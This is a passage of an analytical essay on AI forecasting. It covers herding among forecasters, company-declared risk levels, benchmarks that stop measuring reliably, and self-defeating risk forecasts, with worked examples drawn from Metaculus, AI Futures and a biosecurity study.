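If enthusiasm spread through these pools, a few signs might appear in the published forecasts. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Possible sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Several medians jump to earlier dates after a model release | The model really was better than forecasters expected |
| Disagreement shrinks | Everyone has learned the same useful fact, or the range of possible dates has narrowed with time |
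| Dates move back without contrary evidence | The milestone hasn't arrived yet, the rules are hard to meet, or different people are answering |

A jump in several pools would be stronger evidence of progress if the forecasters had reached their conclusions independently. Lifland says his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because of "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for AI's effect on programming speed than the data alone suggested to him, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher. Deferring to a better-informed colleague can be sensible, and here it made his forecast more cautious. But when the two men's forecasts move together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two forecasters who don't know each other.

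AI Futures' summer update also used three methods, based on time horizons, programming speed and revenue, to forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming what they already believed.

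Uncertainty on the Metaculus question shrank as the date moved earlier. In February 2025, forecasters together gave a 25% chance that the milestone would arrive by December 2025 and a 75% chance that it would arrive by March 2032, a gap of more than six years. By July, the gap was a little over four years, ending in May 2030. A boom might narrow the range like this, but the range would also narrow if good new models led people who had expected a long wait to change their forecasts. In a reply to a reader on AI Futures Project's blog, one of the modellers says that a forecaster's uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence arrives, but may grow if the milestone starts to look further away.

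Published ranges can also combine disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. Herding should mainly reduce the disagreement, but readers can't easily see this when a pool publishes only one combined range.

Disagreement shrank more clearly in forecasts about the laboratory trial. Three months after the first survey, the researchers showed forecasters the trial results and one another's answers, then surveyed them again. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the middle half of the forecasters predicted success rates between 6% and 7.5% in the group with language models. In a group of about 77 people, one more successful novice would raise the rate by roughly the width of that range. The forecasters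 had good evidence for lower numbers, but agreement this close suggests that many were staying near the first result or near each other. Showing them the trial results first and the other answers later would have separated the effects of each.

The move to later dates in the second half of 2025 is the clearest candidate for a reversal. Lifland said he moved his dates because he had corrected errors in his model and seen evidence of "downlift", where AI tools slow programmers down. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. No comparable account exists for the Metaculus crowd as a whole. If there was a bubble on Metaculus, it raised the forecast chance of weakly general AI within two years by perhaps 10 or 15 percentage points. The question's strict rules could explain much of the later slip even without a bubble.

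This would be easier to judge if the same people gave probabilities for fixed deadlines every month. With enough questions, researchers could test those probabilities for excess movement. Individual answers can also be noisy. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster who had compared his dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's later said the comparison was inaccurate, mostly because he had since thought more carefully about his own views.

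### Declared thresholds and worn-out tests

Some milestones depend on a company's judgement of its own product. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium during 2025, and it did. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it also did. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April, so the forecast for that category never resolved.

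A company may declare a high level as a precaution, or delay because declaring one is expensive and brings bad publicity. Forecasters must therefore predict both the model's abilities and the company's behaviour. A sudden change in the median forecast could reflect a rumour about company policy rather than a change in what models can do.

Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that judging this prediction from public evidence could take longer if the most powerful systems stay inside the company. It is also unclear how likely Anthropic thinks the prediction is, since some of its statements suggest more than 50% and others don't.

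Tests can also stop giving reliable measurements as AI improves. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* put a 72% chance on METR's time horizon exceeding 40 hours during the year. METR has since said that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The market on doubling times has a rule for switching to a new set of tasks if METR publishes a clear successor, but whoever applies the rule will have to decide what counts as a clear successor.

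A flawed test can make good forecasters look overconfident. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score around 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training. The 88% forecast may have been too high because of these flaws rather than because models fell short.

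Forecasters get almost no results to learn from on the most serious risks. If the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, a panel could wait three centuries for one. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts put a one-in-five chance on AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities, or causing harm that could kill millions, within the next five years. This forecast combines a capability with a disaster that might follow from it, so it could be hard to score even in 2031.

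Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that skilled forecasters could partly substitute for subject experts in estimating AI risks. They also suggested using language models to simulate experts. Some participants worried that this method is new and lacks empirical support, but there was strong interest in testing it. Simulation would be cheap enough to repeat every week, but many copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

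### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning about a dangerous capability may lead governments or companies to prevent the harm. The warning can then look like a false alarm, even though it was correct when forecasters gave it.

In the 2025 biological study, experts estimated the yearly epidemic risk if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

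Now suppose that a panel's forecast influences whether anyone adopts these measures. If the panel says 1.25%, officials are certain to act, and if it says 0.4%, they do nothing. In between, the chance of action rises in a straight line. A forecast of 1.25% then makes the true risk 0.4%, and a forecast of 0.4% makes it 1.25%. Only 0.825% agrees with its own consequences, because it gives the measures a 50% chance:

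0.5 × 1.25% + 0.5 × 0.4% = 0.825%

Feedback strength is −1 in this example because raising the forecast by one point lowers the true risk by one point. High forecasts lowered prices in the laboratory crop markets in a similar way. A panel that reported last year's risk would alternate between 1.25% and 0.4%. Its forecasts would repeatedly boom and bust, even though nobody had copied anyone or misread the evidence. A real panel has far less influence on the law, so the effect should be much weaker.

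Some forecasters already account for such reactions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's population, partly because some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. Two panelists can therefore agree about AI's future capabilities and still give very different probabilities of disaster.

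Forecasts can also speed up what they predict. If investors believe that a powerful system is two years away, they may pay for the computers needed to build it. The feedback is then positive, as in the laboratory asset markets, although an investment boom can't produce the system if the underlying method doesn't work.

Asking for separate forecasts with and without safeguards, as the biological study did, distinguishes beliefs about the technology from guesses about how people will respond. AI Futures does something similar for its dates by assuming that nobody slows down. But only one of these scenarios can happen, so if governments adopt the safeguards, nobody will find out whether 1.25% was the right estimate without them.
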